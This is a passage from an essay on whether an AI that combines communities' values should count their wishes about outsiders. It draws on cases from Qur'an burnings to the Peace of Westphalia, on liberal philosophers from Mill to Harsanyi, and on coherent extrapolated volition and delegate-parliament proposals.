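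The dispute also shows that separate laws need not reduce the conduct one side condemns. The Society of Family Planning, which surveys American abortion providers, estimated that the monthly number of abortions rose from about 80,000 in 2022 to about 95,000 in 2024. By the end of 2024, about a quarter were provided by telehealth, roughly half of them under shield laws. Separate laws work for a Texan who only wanted to keep abortion clinics out of Texas. They work poorly for one who wanted Texans to stop having abortions, and they have failed for one who wanted abortion to stop everywhere. Campaigners on both sides now put much of their effort into national rules, as Calabresi and Fish would have predicted.

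### Burning the Qur'an in Scandinavia

Countries keep separate rules on the largest scale, and Qur'an burnings in Sweden and Denmark tested whether one country can allow an act that people elsewhere regard as desecration without causing conflict abroad. In June 2023, Salwan Momika, an Iraqi refugee, burned pages of a Qur'an outside a Stockholm mosque during a Muslim holiday. Sweden had no law against blasphemy. The following month, a crowd in Baghdad stormed the Swedish embassy and set it on fire, and Iraq expelled Sweden's ambassador.

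Some of the objectors lived in Sweden and had an exposure concern that Swedish authorities could have met by moving the protest. Most lived thousands of kilometres away and knew about the burning because Momika and others had put it online. They might have had an exposure concern too, although the governments that protested asked Sweden to stop the burning itself, not just the videos. In July 2023, the United Nations Human Rights Council voted 28 to 12 for a resolution that called on states to prevent and prosecute acts of religious hatred. Most of the countries that voted against it were Western, and they defended free expression.

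Denmark abolished its old ban on blasphemy in 2017, but in December 2023 its parliament voted by 94 to 77 to forbid the improper treatment of writings that a recognised religious community holds sacred. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The government defended the law mainly on security grounds, arguing that Qur'an burnings had made Denmark a target for terrorists and damaged its relations abroad, and did not claim that the Qur'an was holy.

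The Danish ban covers acts in public and acts that someone intends to spread widely, for example by filming them, so a Dane may still burn a Qur'an alone at home. The law therefore does a good deal for Muslims who do not want to see or hear of desecration, but nothing for those who want it never to occur. Perhaps few people would complain about an act that nobody could ever discover, but parliament had its own reasons for not banning secret burnings, which do not endanger embassies.

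Denmark's law is the closest to a bargain, although there was no formal agreement. Danes gave up a freedom that few of them used, and hoped for safety and better relations in return. The law also risks rewarding threats, as opposition parties objected during the debate, because people who set fire to embassies may conclude that it works.

Sweden kept its law, though its government studied whether police could refuse permits for such gatherings on security grounds. The government had reason to calm the dispute because Turkey was delaying Sweden's entry into NATO. In January 2025, a gunman killed Momika the day before a verdict was due in his trial for incitement against an ethnic group. A few days later, the court convicted his fellow protester of the same offence, largely for what he had said about Muslims at the burnings. Swedish law thus protects Muslims from hatred without protecting the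 Quran itself. A believer may find that distinction strange, and may feel insulted that a court treats harm to him as more serious than harm to scripture.

### Blocking content country by country

Internet companies can restrict information by place more precisely than governments can restrict conduct. A website can detect roughly where a visitor is and hide an item in one country while showing it in another.

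The film *Innocence of Muslims* made this practice famous. The crude video, made in California, mocked the Prophet Muhammad. In September 2012, it spread on YouTube with Arabic dubbing, and dozens of people died in the protests that followed. The White House asked Google, YouTube's owner, to check whether the video broke the site's rules. Google decided that it did not and left it up in most of the world, but blocked it in countries where it was illegal, such as India and Indonesia. Google also chose to block it in Egypt and Libya because of the violence.

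When Google did not remove the video, Pakistan blocked all of YouTube. It lifted the block in January 2016, after Google launched a Pakistani version of the site. For more than three years, viewers in Pakistan had also lost access to millions of harmless videos.

Blocking a video locally addresses concerns about exposure to it fairly well, at least among people who don't use software that hides their location. But many of the protesters demanded that the video be removed everywhere or that America punish its maker, and local blocking did neither. It also had no effect on the rumours about the video, which most protesters had probably never watched.

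Such filters are harder to build for chatbots than for films. A company can find the copies of a film, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time, so its filter has to predict what will offend. In July 2025, an Ankara court ordered that about 50 posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, be blocked in Turkey on the social network X. Prosecutors said that Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. The order did not ban Grok itself.

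The Turkish case combines sanctity, loyalty and politics. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and prosecutors have used that law against thousands of critics. A court order defending Atatürk's memory might express a value that most Turks hold, but the same order also protects a sitting politician from abuse. An AI that inferred Turkish values from court orders would mix that shared value with the protection of politicians.

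A later dispute began around the start of 2026, when users of Grok produced large numbers of sexual images of real women without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January. X then said it would stop Grok from making images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images were illegal. A local block was a remedy for Indonesians who objected to indecent images on their own screens, but a poor one for a woman whose picture someone abroad had altered, because the image would still exist and people outside her country could still see it. She has a much stronger claim than a distant stranger who is merely offended, since the image is of her, but both want the company to apply the same rule in every country.

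### People who leave, and people who betray

States often try to keep authority over members who have left, but Hong Kong's national security law, which Beijing imposed in June 2020, also covers outsiders. Article 37 applies the law to the city's permanent residents wherever they are. Article 38 applies it to anyone else who commits its offences against Hong Kong from outside the city. These offences are secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces. Read literally, Article 38 covers a Norwegian who has never been to Hong Kong but campaigns in Oslo for its independence.

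Loyalty rules normally bind only members, but Article 38 applies one to outsiders. In practice, the authorities have mainly pursued people with a connection to the city. In July 2023, police offered HK$1 million for information leading to the arrest of each of eight activists living abroad, and they later added others. Britain, Canada, Australia and several other countries had already suspended their extradition treaties with Hong Kong, so activists who stayed there were fairly safe.

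In 2025, Hong Kong police charged the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in the United States, with trying to deal with her finances. Separate rules protect a person who has left a community, but the community can still put pressure on the people and property they left behind. Beijing has obvious political reasons to silence its critics, and the law doesn't show how many people in Hong Kong regard them as traitors.

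Rules also differ on apostasy, the abandonment of a faith. The Pew Research Center counted 22 countries with laws against it in 2019. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to change religion. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on it, partly because of that clause.

Two cases show how the right to leave a community can fail even when no one closes a border. In Malaysia, Islamic courts handle family matters for Muslims, and civil courts handle them for other citizens. Lina Joy, who was born a Muslim and became a Christian, asked the government to remove the word "Islam" from her identity card so that she could marry a Christian. In 2007, the Federal Court ruled that she first needed an Islamic court to confirm that she had left the faith, which left the decision to the community she wanted to leave.

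In 2014, a Sudanese court sentenced Meriam Ibrahim to death for apostasy, treating her as a Muslim because her father was one. She said she had never been a Muslim, and her Christian mother had brought her up. After protests from foreign governments and campaigners, an appeal court freed her and she left the country. Sudan abolished the death penalty for apostasy in 2020. Foreign pressure overrode the court's decision in her case, but the dispute was over who counted as a member, which any system of separate community rules has to settle before it can apply a rule about leaving.

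Refugee law offers a narrower solution. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a country must not return people to a place where they would face persecution for their religion. The convention binds the countries that receive refugees, and does not require the home country to approve of their leaving or to change its law for those who stay. A community that wants only to keep its rules within its own borders therefore loses very little.

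### Partitions that lasted

In some societies, the law that applies to a person depends on their community rather than on where they live. In India, the British administration decided in 1772 that its courts should apply Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims in matters such as marriage and inheritance. Much of that system survives. Christians and Parsis also have their own family laws, and couples can choose a civil marriage under a secular law passed in 1954.

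India's separate family laws for each religious community have lasted so long partly because they cover matters in which neighbours have little stake. A Hindu family is unlikely to feel defiled by how a Muslim family divides an estate. The system is weakest when a matter involves more than one community, as interfaith marriage does. Several Indian states restrict conversion for the sake of marriage because some families regard a daughter's conversion as a loss to the whole community.

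The strongest pressure to change a community's law has come from its own members, especially women. In 2017, after Muslim women brought a case, India's Supreme Court struck down a form of divorce in which a Muslim husband could end a marriage by saying one word three times. In 2025, Uttarakhand replaced the separate family laws with a single code for everyone except its tribal communities. Supporters described the code as equality for women. Many Muslims saw it as a Hindu nationalist government imposing the majority's rules, and both descriptions may be accurate.

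The Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred mostly German-speaking states, probably had the most successful religious partition. A treaty of 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. That gave every prince a stake in his neighbours' conversions, and by 1618 the empire was at war. The Peace of Westphalia ended the war in 1648, after millions had died. Its religious terms lasted, with some violations, until the empire dissolved in 1806.

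The negotiators changed the earlier partition in several ways:

1. They chose a fixed date. Each territory's public religion, and the ownership of church property, returned to what it had been on 1 January 1624 in most of the empire.
2. They took the choice of religion away from princes. When the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 in order to gain the Polish throne, Saxony remained Lutheran.
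3. They gave dissenters some protection. People whose faith had no public rights in their territory could often worship at home, and those who had to emigrate were to have several years to do so.
4. They prevented either side from outvoting the other. In religious matters, Catholics and Protestants in the imperial assembly met separately and had to reach an agreement.

The fixed date removed much of the reward for aggression, since a prince who won over or conquered a territory could no longer lawfully change its religion. The separate votes meant neither side had to fear becoming a minority. The partition could not have worked without these shared rules. However, the Habsburg emperors kept most of their own lands outside the terms and went on suppressing Protestant worship there.

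Retaliation helped to enforce the rest. In Heidelberg, a wall inside the Church of the Holy Spirit separated the Catholic choir from the Protestant nave. In 1719, the Catholic ruler took the whole building, and Protestant princes elsewhere responded by closing Catholic churches in their own territories. The ruler gave the nave back and moved his court to Mannheim. The wall was rebuilt and stood until 1936. This is the tit-for-tat strategy that Saari and Petron recommend, and it worked because each side had members living under the other's rule. It was also hard on the Catholics who lost their churches over a quarrel in another state.

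The arrangement worked less well in Salzburg. In 1731, the archbishop ordered his Protestant subjects to leave, some of them within days, and about 20,000 people went. Protestant governments protested that he had broken the treaty's rules on notice. They obtained somewhat better terms for those with property, and Prussia gave many of the exiles land. Although the archbishop had violated the rules on leaving, the dispute ended in separation instead of a new religious war.

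The settlement worked even though neither side gave up its beliefs about the other. Catholics still held that Protestants were heretics and that their worship offended God wherever it took place. Pope Innocent X condemned the religious terms and declared them void. The negotiators had expected this and had written into the treaty that no such protest would have any force.

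## Arguments over whether wishes about outsiders should count

Under the Peace of Westphalia, Catholic beliefs about Protestant worship had no legal effect in Protestant territory. A designer could treat community A's wishes about community B the same way. The AI would extrapolate everything A's members want but apply only their wishes about their own share. When it combined the communities' values, it would give no weight to their wish that B stop making images of the prophet. B could then continue without a vote or bargaining over the images.

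A would still lose something. R. M. Hare's *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* argues that frustrating a person's desire harms their interests even if they never find out or have died. Hare, a philosopher, thinks a dying man's interests suffer if someone makes him a promise and then breaks it. By this standard, even a secret image harms A's members if they strongly want nobody to make one. Supporters of exclusion must either deny that this is a loss or give a reason for ignoring it.

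### Mill on pork, the Sabbath and the Mormons

Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, offers the classic reason. His argument in the fourth chapter has three main premises:

1. Society may interfere with an adult's conduct only if it harms other people's interests.
2. Taking offence at someone's conduct is not a harm of this kind.
3. A majority usually judges badly when it regulates conduct that does not affect it, because it considers only its own preferences.

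The second premise matters most here. Mill says there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended by it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. But the comparison depends on everyone already agreeing who owns the purse, and A's members deny that the decision whether to depict their prophet belongs to B.

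Mill further supports the premise by asking readers to imagine themselves on the losing side. His example is a country with a Muslim majority that bans pork. He grants that the majority's disgust is real and that they sincerely think God abhors eating it. He notes that Muslims also consider wine forbidden but don't find it disgusting, so their feeling about pork is more than disapproval of breaking a religious rule. He adds that the ban would not be religious persecution, because no religion requires eating pork. He concludes that the only sound objection is that the public has no business regulating personal tastes.

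He then turns to Spain, where only Catholics could legally worship in public, and to southern Europeans who found married priests indecent. He argues that a Protestant who wants protection from these Catholics' feelings must also protect the pork eater, or else claim that Protestants may persecute others, but not be persecuted, because Protestants are right.

This principle is much stricter than a partition needs. Mill would stop a community from banning pork among its own unwilling members, whereas a partition would allow the ban and exclude only the wish to extend it to other communities.

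Mill accepts some wishes about what other people do. He supports a law that closes most workplaces on one day a week, because workers can't safely rest while others work. If everyone worked on Sundays, they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. But he rejects laws against Sunday amusements, since these could only be justified by the belief that the amusements are religiously wrong. He says nobody has shown that God commissioned society to avenge offences that don't also wrong other people. A designer who followed Mill would have to examine the reason for a wish, because people could want the same Sunday law to protect workers' rest or to enforce a commandment.

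Mill is harshest about a campaigner who claimed that the sale of alcohol violated his "social rights". Mill thought this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, which would justify any restriction. The campaigner had turned a concern about how people behave anywhere into a legal claim against all his neighbours.

Mill disliked Mormon polygamy and thought it violated the principle of liberty. He still opposed sending an expedition to end it, provided that the Mormons attacked nobody, they let dissatisfied members leave, and the people who suffered under polygamy had not asked other communities for help. He said critics could send missionaries instead.

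### Distress at the mere knowledge of an act

A century later, in 1957, England's Wolfenden Committee raised the question again when it recommended, by 12 votes to 1, that the law stop punishing private sex between consenting men. Patrick Devlin, a judge, attacked the committee's reasoning, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to him in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963).

Hart argued that if the law may protect people from the distress of just knowing that others do wrong in private, it may also protect them from the distress of knowing that others do things they merely don't want done. The law would then punish people simply because somebody objected to their conduct. People would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to, which Hart considered hardly freedom at all.

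A believer could reply that moral horror differs from dislike, and that an AI might tell them apart better than a court could. But even if only sincere moral objections counted, those of a thousand communities would cover much of ordinary life, including diet, dress, music and marriage.

Hart's argument is about a right to protection, which would let an objector prevent the act. It does not show that the objector's distress should count for nothing, because a wish can count for something and still lose to a more important one. The argument therefore supports a rule against enforcing A's values in B better than it supports giving those values no standing.

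The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to defend such a rule in "Rights, Goals and Fairness" (reprinted in Nino 1992). Scanlon thinks many rights divide up forms of control that people are in conflict over. Someone defending a right has to predict what would happen without it, judge that outcome unacceptable, and predict that the right would prevent it. Without the rule about the images, communities might keep trying to govern one another. A's wish could count when everyone decides how to divide control, but not each time B uses its share.

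Scanlon does not regard such rights as absolute. In a drought, a village might limit each household to one bucket of water a day, but keeping to the limit would be pointless if the pump house were on fire. A rule that leaves communities alone could also have exceptions for emergencies, though the communities would have to agree on what counts as an emergency.

Another essay in the collection edited by Nino could make the rule easier for A to accept. The philosopher David Lyons imagines that some men assault Alvin during a public speech. The law against assault protects Alvin whether or not he had a right to speak. Similarly, A can agree never to attack B without conceding that B has a right to make the images, which many of A's members might consider blasphemous to concede.

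### Counting each person once

Ronald Dworkin's argument for exclusion, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), is about fair counting, not harm. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguishes personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what others do or get. He starts from the premise that a government must treat everyone with equal concern and respect. Adding up preferences seems to do this because each person counts once. His further premise is that external preferences corrupt the count, since they make what one person gets depend on how much others like or approve of that person.

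Dworkin illustrates this with a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but prefer the pool because they admire athletes. The theatre wins by 45 to 40 if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if all preferences do. He says the second method counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wish and again for the wish of those who admire them.

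Hart disputed this in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), which the collection by Nino also includes. He argued that nobody in the town has two votes. The 15 admirers have one each, and leaving them out would give them none. Hart also denied that losing to such preferences shows contempt for the losers, because it shows only that too few people agreed with them.

Hart is right about the arithmetic. Dworkin's remaining claim is that some matters belong to the person whose life they concern, so other people should have no vote on them. That may be true, but it does not follow from counting everyone equally. Excluding A's wish on Dworkin's grounds would also exclude a third community's wish that B remain free, because that is an external preference too.

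External preferences are also hard to remove completely. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) lists personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. For example, a trader from A may want to visit B's market only if it displays no images. His wish concerns his own visit, but he has it only because he thinks nobody should make the images. A filter based only on the subject of a wish would not remove this one.

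The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion from utilitarianism, which judges actions or rules by how well they satisfy people's preferences overall. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This step closely resembles value extrapolation. He then excludes any true preferences that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so their other preferences still count.

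This rule would exclude the wish of a member of A who wants B's painters to suffer, but not that of the woman in A who believes God forbade the images to everyone and wants B to stop for B's own good. Harsanyi gives no clear test for cases between these two. He mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson proposed respecting only legitimate interests, but says Nelson never clearly defined them.

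By 1992, Harsanyi had broadened his rule. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he says we should exclude all external preferences from social utility, the measure used to compare outcomes for society as a whole. The devout woman's wish would then not count, however kind her motive.

Harsanyi separately discusses which desires should count when measuring how well a person's own life is going. Other philosophers had suggested ignoring desires about the distant future or remote parts of the universe. Harsanyi doubts that a special rule is necessary, because sensible people would give such desires very low priority, especially if they were well informed. But people have protested against Qur'an burnings that took place thousands of kilometres away. They might care less after reflection, though Harsanyi offers no evidence that they would.

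### Devlin and Feinberg on moral offence

Devlin argues that a society consists partly of shared moral ideas, that it can fall apart without them, and that it may take the steps it needs to preserve itself. Because even private immorality can weaken those ideas, he thinks the law may suppress it, as it suppresses treason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes his conclusion that it is impossible "to set theoretical limits" to the law's power to suppress immorality.

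Devlin favoured restraint in practice. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* describes the "elastic" principles he used to limit the law, which were that it should tolerate as much individual liberty as possible and be slow to act on strong feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he did not think English moral feeling around 1960 was widespread or intense enough to put consensual homosexual sex beyond toleration, but he thought feeling against cruelty to animals was strong enough to justify laws against it.

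Hart doubted the premise that every society has a right to preserve itself. If a society exists mainly to persecute a minority, its disintegration might be morally better than its survival. Whether a society has this right therefore depends on what it is like and what it must do to survive.

Even if Devlin is right, his argument gives little support to a conduct-anywhere concern. A's shared morality is in danger only if its own members lose their convictions. Images that none of them see can't have that effect, and images that reach A raise concerns about exposure and membership instead. To justify a ban in B, Devlin would have to treat all the communities as one society with a shared morality, but people propose partitions because the communities don't share one. His argument best supports A's right to enforce its rules within A.

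Courts consider how wicked an offender was when they set a sentence. According to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Devlin also argued that liberals must either give up this practice or accept laws against harmless wrongdoing. Feinberg believed they could avoid both. One reply, which Hart had sketched, is that a court can consider the wickedness of a harmful act without punishing wickedness that harms nobody. Similarly, if someone from B stole a relic from A, an AI could treat A's reverence for it as making the theft worse, without letting that reverence create new offences in B.

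Feinberg came closer to A's position in *Offense to Others* (1985). He recognised a profound kind of offence that differs from ordinary nuisances such as noise and smells. People feel it because they think an act is wrong, and they can feel it without witnessing the act. His examples include the mistreatment of corpses and the desecration of sacred symbols.

But Feinberg strictly limited what the law could do about it. When someone performs the act in public, the law may weigh how serious the offence is and how easily people could avoid it against the act's value and whether it could be done elsewhere. People who suffer only from knowing about a private act usually object that it is immoral, without claiming that it wrongs them personally. Banning the act on that basis would punish immorality as such, which he rejected. He made an exception for people with a personal grievance, such as a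 widow who learns that someone has abused her husband's body.

In A, this distinction oddly gives a member who says the images insult him a better claim than the woman who says they insult God, although her objection is less self-centred. If only personal complaints counted, communities would learn to present all their objections as personal.

### Slavery and cruelty to animals

The most serious objection to excluding wishes about outsiders is that it would also exclude wishes almost everyone would want to count. Suppose community D keeps slaves, and community E wants nobody anywhere to own a slave. No one from E is enslaved, and D's slaves never cross the border. E's members have a conduct-anywhere concern of the same form as A's. If wishes about outsiders don't count, E's opposition to slavery in D doesn't count either. The same is true of people in E who oppose the torture of animals in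 D.

The usual reply is that slavery, unlike images, has victims. The slaves have their own wishes, which are as personal as wishes can be, so the AI can protect them without consulting E. Another essay in Nino's collection supports this reply. In it, the philosopher Carl Wellman points out that third parties can uphold someone's right, as when a passer-by overpowers a mugger. E's members would be like the passer-by, defending a right that belongs to the slave, and their own feelings about slavery would be irrelevant.

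The reply works for slaves only if the partition already contains certain rules. Suppose D has 90 free people and 10 slaves. If D decides who its members are, it may leave out the slaves, and an AI that extrapolates the wishes of the other 90 might find unanimous support for slavery. If all 100 people count but the majority decides, the slaves still lose. Reflection might change the owners' minds, but a designer can't rely on it. Harsanyi notes in the 1977 essay that most people who grew up in slave-holding societies claimed to see clearly that their society's practices were right.

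Two shared rules would protect the slaves: every human being counts as a member of some community, and everyone may leave, since a person who is free to leave at any time is not a slave. But both rules govern how D treats people in its own territory, so E's wish to apply them there is a wish about outsiders. If such wishes don't count, E cannot help choose the rules, and the designers have to impose them on their own authority.

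Mill would probably let E intervene if the slaves asked for help. That condition protects people who know of other ways of life and can send a message, but it is much less useful to those who can't communicate or have learned to accept their position. Mill saw this difficulty in the case of Mormon wives. He thought custom had taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so many would rather be one of several wives than not marry. He still regarded their marriages as no less voluntary than others. An AI could improve on his test by asking what the people affected would want if they were better informed, instead of waiting for them to complain.

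Animals can't leave, ask for help or reflect on how people treat them. They aren't members of D with a say in its values, so D's extrapolated values protect them only if D's people care about them. Hart held that laws against cruelty to animals serve to prevent the animals' suffering, not to enforce morality. That is a good reason to take animals into account, but an AI can act on it only if its designers have already decided that animals matter for their own sake, and D may disagree.

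### Whom an act can wrong

A believer can give the same reply as E. A's members might say that the images do have a victim, because they wrong God or the prophet. Others might say that abortion wrongs the unborn, that building over a cemetery wrongs the dead, or that a mine wrongs a sacred mountain. In each case, the objector claims to be defending someone or something else.

| Supposed victim | Could an AI find out what the victim wants? | Who might deny that the act wrongs the victim |
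|---|---|---|
| A slave | Yes, by extrapolating the slave's values | Owners who regard slaves as property |
| An animal | Partly, from signs of pain and fear | Communities that think only humans matter morally |
| The unborn | Not early in pregnancy | People who think moral standing begins later |
| The dead | Partly, from what they wanted while alive | People who think interests end at death |
| God | Only from believers' accounts | Non-believers, and believers with a different account |
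| A river or mountain | Only through a human guardian | People who see land as a resource |

Several of these claims have support outside religion. Hare's view implies that we can harm the dead by frustrating what they wanted. In 2017, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in keeping with Māori belief, and appointed guardians to speak for it. Some atheists also oppose abortion.

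Supporters of exclusion might look for a definition of harm that settles the matter. Feinberg's harm principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, supports criminal laws that prevent harm to "persons other than the actor", but it doesn't specify who counts as a person. Hart reports that in 1955 the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts that drafts model laws, recommended legalising private sex between consenting adults, partly because it did no harm to "the secular interests of the community". The word "secular" excludes harm to God by definition. Even so, the institute's members approved the recommendation by only 35 votes to 24.

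The capacity to feel might be a better basis. Harsanyi argues in his 1977 essay that we can't directly observe other people's feelings, so we assume that people who behave as we do also feel much as we do, once we allow for differences in taste and upbringing. He calls this the similarity postulate and admits that no experiment can test it directly. He applies it to human beings, but it extends fairly naturally to a dog that yelps and limps, though not to a mountain. Believers learn of God's displeasure from scripture rather than behaviour.

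This basis would separate slavery and cruelty from blasphemy. There is a good case for it, because every community relies on the similarity postulate in daily life, while no scripture has authority in all of them. But the believer can fairly answer that the postulate only covers who has feelings. The claim that only beings with feelings matter is a further moral view, and many communities reject it.

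So a designer can't avoid taking sides. A filter that protects slaves and animals imposes a moral rule on D, one that ignores both imposes D's view on E, and one that protects God's honour imposes A's view on B. Even a partition that looks neutral contains a shared moral rule about whom an act can wrong, and the AI uses that rule to decide which wishes to treat as defending a victim and which to dismiss as interference.

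This does not make all such rules equally good. Hart distinguishes positive morality, which is the morality a group accepts, from critical morality, the general principles we use to judge what groups accept. A's morality may endorse stopping the images everywhere, but that alone doesn't justify stopping them, just as D's acceptance of slavery doesn't justify slavery. The designers' morality is also the positive morality of a particular group, so they would have to defend their list of possible victims with arguments and evidence and could not present it as a technical setting.

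Hart's arguments may not extend to every case on the list. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* stresses that he was writing about sexual morality in particular. Sex between two consenting adults is unlikely to have a hidden victim, so the debate in England could largely ignore the question that divides A from B.

### Partial weight, exposure and consent

An AI could give wishes about outsiders less weight instead of ignoring them. In Janeba's example with 60 conservatives, a national ban scored higher than local rules because one liberal's act caused distress of 60, while preventing it caused a loss of 39.5. Apart from the liberal's own loss of 20, these amounts came entirely from feelings about someone else's conduct. If the AI counts those feelings at half weight, the distress falls to 30 and the loss to 29.75, so the ban still scores slightly higher. Local rules score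 higher only if the feelings count for less than about 49% of their full weight.

With 100 times as many people, local rules win only if the AI counts people's feelings about outsiders at less than about 0.5% of their full weight. The liberal's own loss does not grow with the population, so any fixed discount on those feelings fails once there are enough onlookers.

Scanlon suggests another approach, giving priority to the most urgent interests even over the less urgent interests of more people. The liberal's loss of 20 would then outweigh any number of losses of 1, and a slave's interest in freedom would outweigh the convenience of any number of owners. But it would not always protect B. The images might distress a devout person more deeply than a ban would distress any painter, and Scanlon admits that everything depends on how we rank urgency.

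A simpler rule would count only people's wishes about what they themselves are exposed to. The Wolfenden Committee took a similar approach. It unanimously recommended a law to drive prostitution "off the streets" because soliciting offended ordinary citizens, but it did not recommend making prostitution illegal. An AI could likewise keep B's images out of A and ignore them elsewhere, which would benefit A's members without letting them govern B. But the same rule would let D satisfy E by keeping its slaves out of sight. A designer would therefore need a separate rule for victims, and would have to decide who counts as one, which is contested.

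A third possibility is to count a wish about outsiders only if the people it affects consent. Thomas Cederborg has proposed such a rule for AI. B would stop making images only if its people agreed, so the rule resembles bargaining, or Gibbard's idea of waiving a right. It would protect B very well. In D, however, both slaves and owners are affected. Slavery continues if the owners' consent is necessary, and if only the slaves' consent matters, the AI has again decided who the victims are.

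Consent also depends on what happens to people who refuse. In a footnote, Mill describes the Parsees, who fled Persia for western India. Hindu rulers let them stay if they ate no beef, and later Muslim rulers required them to give up pork as well. Their religion forbade neither meat, but by Mill's time avoiding both had become their own custom. An AI that asked them then would have found them willing and seen no conflict, even though their ancestors had accepted the first condition as refugees with few other places to go.

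Animals can't consent, so a guardian would have to decide for them. D might appoint a farmer and E a vegetarian, and the choice between the two would settle the dispute.

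## How proposed AI designs handle wishes about outsiders

Proposals for what a highly capable AI should do rarely mention blasphemy or treason. But each contains some rule for combining people's wishes or keeping them apart, and that rule determines what happens to community A's wish that no one depict its prophet. The result often depends on details the designers chose for other reasons.

### Coherence in CEV

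CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many people's wishes without strong disagreement. A wish adds more to coherence if the person feels strongly about it or has a settled philosophy behind it. It adds less if it is muddled, meaning it contradicts itself, or spread, meaning the AI can't predict what the person would want. A mild, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

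Yudkowsky adds two rules that favour caution. Blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, and the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He proposes these rules because extrapolated people may be so unlike us that we can't follow their thinking. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake they have.

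At first, both rules seem to help A, because it asks the AI to prevent something and its members feel strongly. Suppose they are a tenth of humanity and most other people would only mildly enjoy being free to make pictures of A's prophet. A then resembles the determined 10% in Yudkowsky's example. Arbital similarly suggests that even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would not get much out of hurting them. Most people would not get much out of pictures of A's prophet either.

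The comparison changes once the AI counts B's objection to being ruled. B's people may care little about the images but a great deal about who governs them. "Do not let A's religion rule us" is also a wish for the AI to prevent something. Communities that never make images have a reason to share this wish, because A or someone else might object to their customs next. Many people would then strongly disagree with any ban, so the wish for one would not cohere. CEV would do nothing about the images, and B would go on making them.

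A ban may also need more agreement than its wording suggests. Yudkowsky says that ruling out a narrow slice of possible futures takes less consensus than steering humanity into one. Stopping a single image rules out very little, but ensuring that nobody ever makes one anywhere could rule out most futures in which B governs itself, so it looks more like steering humanity into a narrow slice. A's members could fairly reply that they are only asking people not to do one thing. To settle this, designers would need a way to measure how wide a slice is, which Yudkowsky's 2004 essay does not supply. He called his measures of spread and muddle ad hoc and expected to replace them.

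Doing nothing also gives B everything it wants and A nothing. Arbital suggests another approach for a simpler disagreement, in which two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. If there is no juice they both like, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide who wins. Looking for such a compromise suits an exposure concern, because B may hardly care whether its pictures reach A. A conduct-anywhere concern may allow no such compromise, and flipping a coin would then give A an even chance of a worldwide ban, far more than CEV's rules on coherence would give it.

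### A parliament of extrapolated delegates

CEV could also settle disagreements by negotiation. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where delegates of each theory bargain and vote. In the AI version, each delegate represents a person's extrapolated wishes. A delegate who cares greatly about one decision can give way on others in exchange for support on that one, which should help a small community with a few intense concerns.

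The delegates bargain as if a lottery would choose one of their votes to decide everything, although no lottery takes place. This assumption, called the random-dictator baseline, protects minorities because the majority has to bargain as if the minority might win. Without it, 51% of the delegates could ignore the other 49%. Thomas Cederborg points out that a united majority with only a slight preference for hurting everyone else could then have the AI do it.

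Cederborg found that the lottery also gives great power to anyone who wants other people to suffer. In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrates this with 1% of the population who would create a hell for everyone but themselves, where hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The calculation for an ordinary person goes as follows:

1. Give heaven a value of 1, nothing a value of 0 and hell a value of −100.
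2. In the lottery, there is a 99% chance that the winner would create heaven and a 1% chance that the winner would create hell.
3. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01.
4. A future worth 0 is better than that, so the ordinary person's delegate would accept one.

The 1% can therefore demand the entire future for themselves in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky assumes that they really want hell for the others, so they are not bluffing. If they were only 0.5% of the population, the lottery would be worth 0.495 to everyone else, so they could still demand about half of the future.

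Wanting a ban gives a group far less power than wanting punishment. In the one-sided game, B gets 1 if it makes images and 0 if it makes none. Suppose B's payoff rises evenly with the number of images, everyone outside the group would leave B free to make them, and being punished for making them would be worth −100 to B's people.

| Who makes the demand | What they would do if they won the lottery | Value of the lottery to B | Largest cut in images B would accept |
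|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people | Ban the images | 0.9 | A tenth |
| 1% of people | Ban the images | 0.99 | A hundredth |
| 0.1% of people | Punish B | 0.899 | About a tenth |
| 1% of people | Punish B | −0.01 | All of them |

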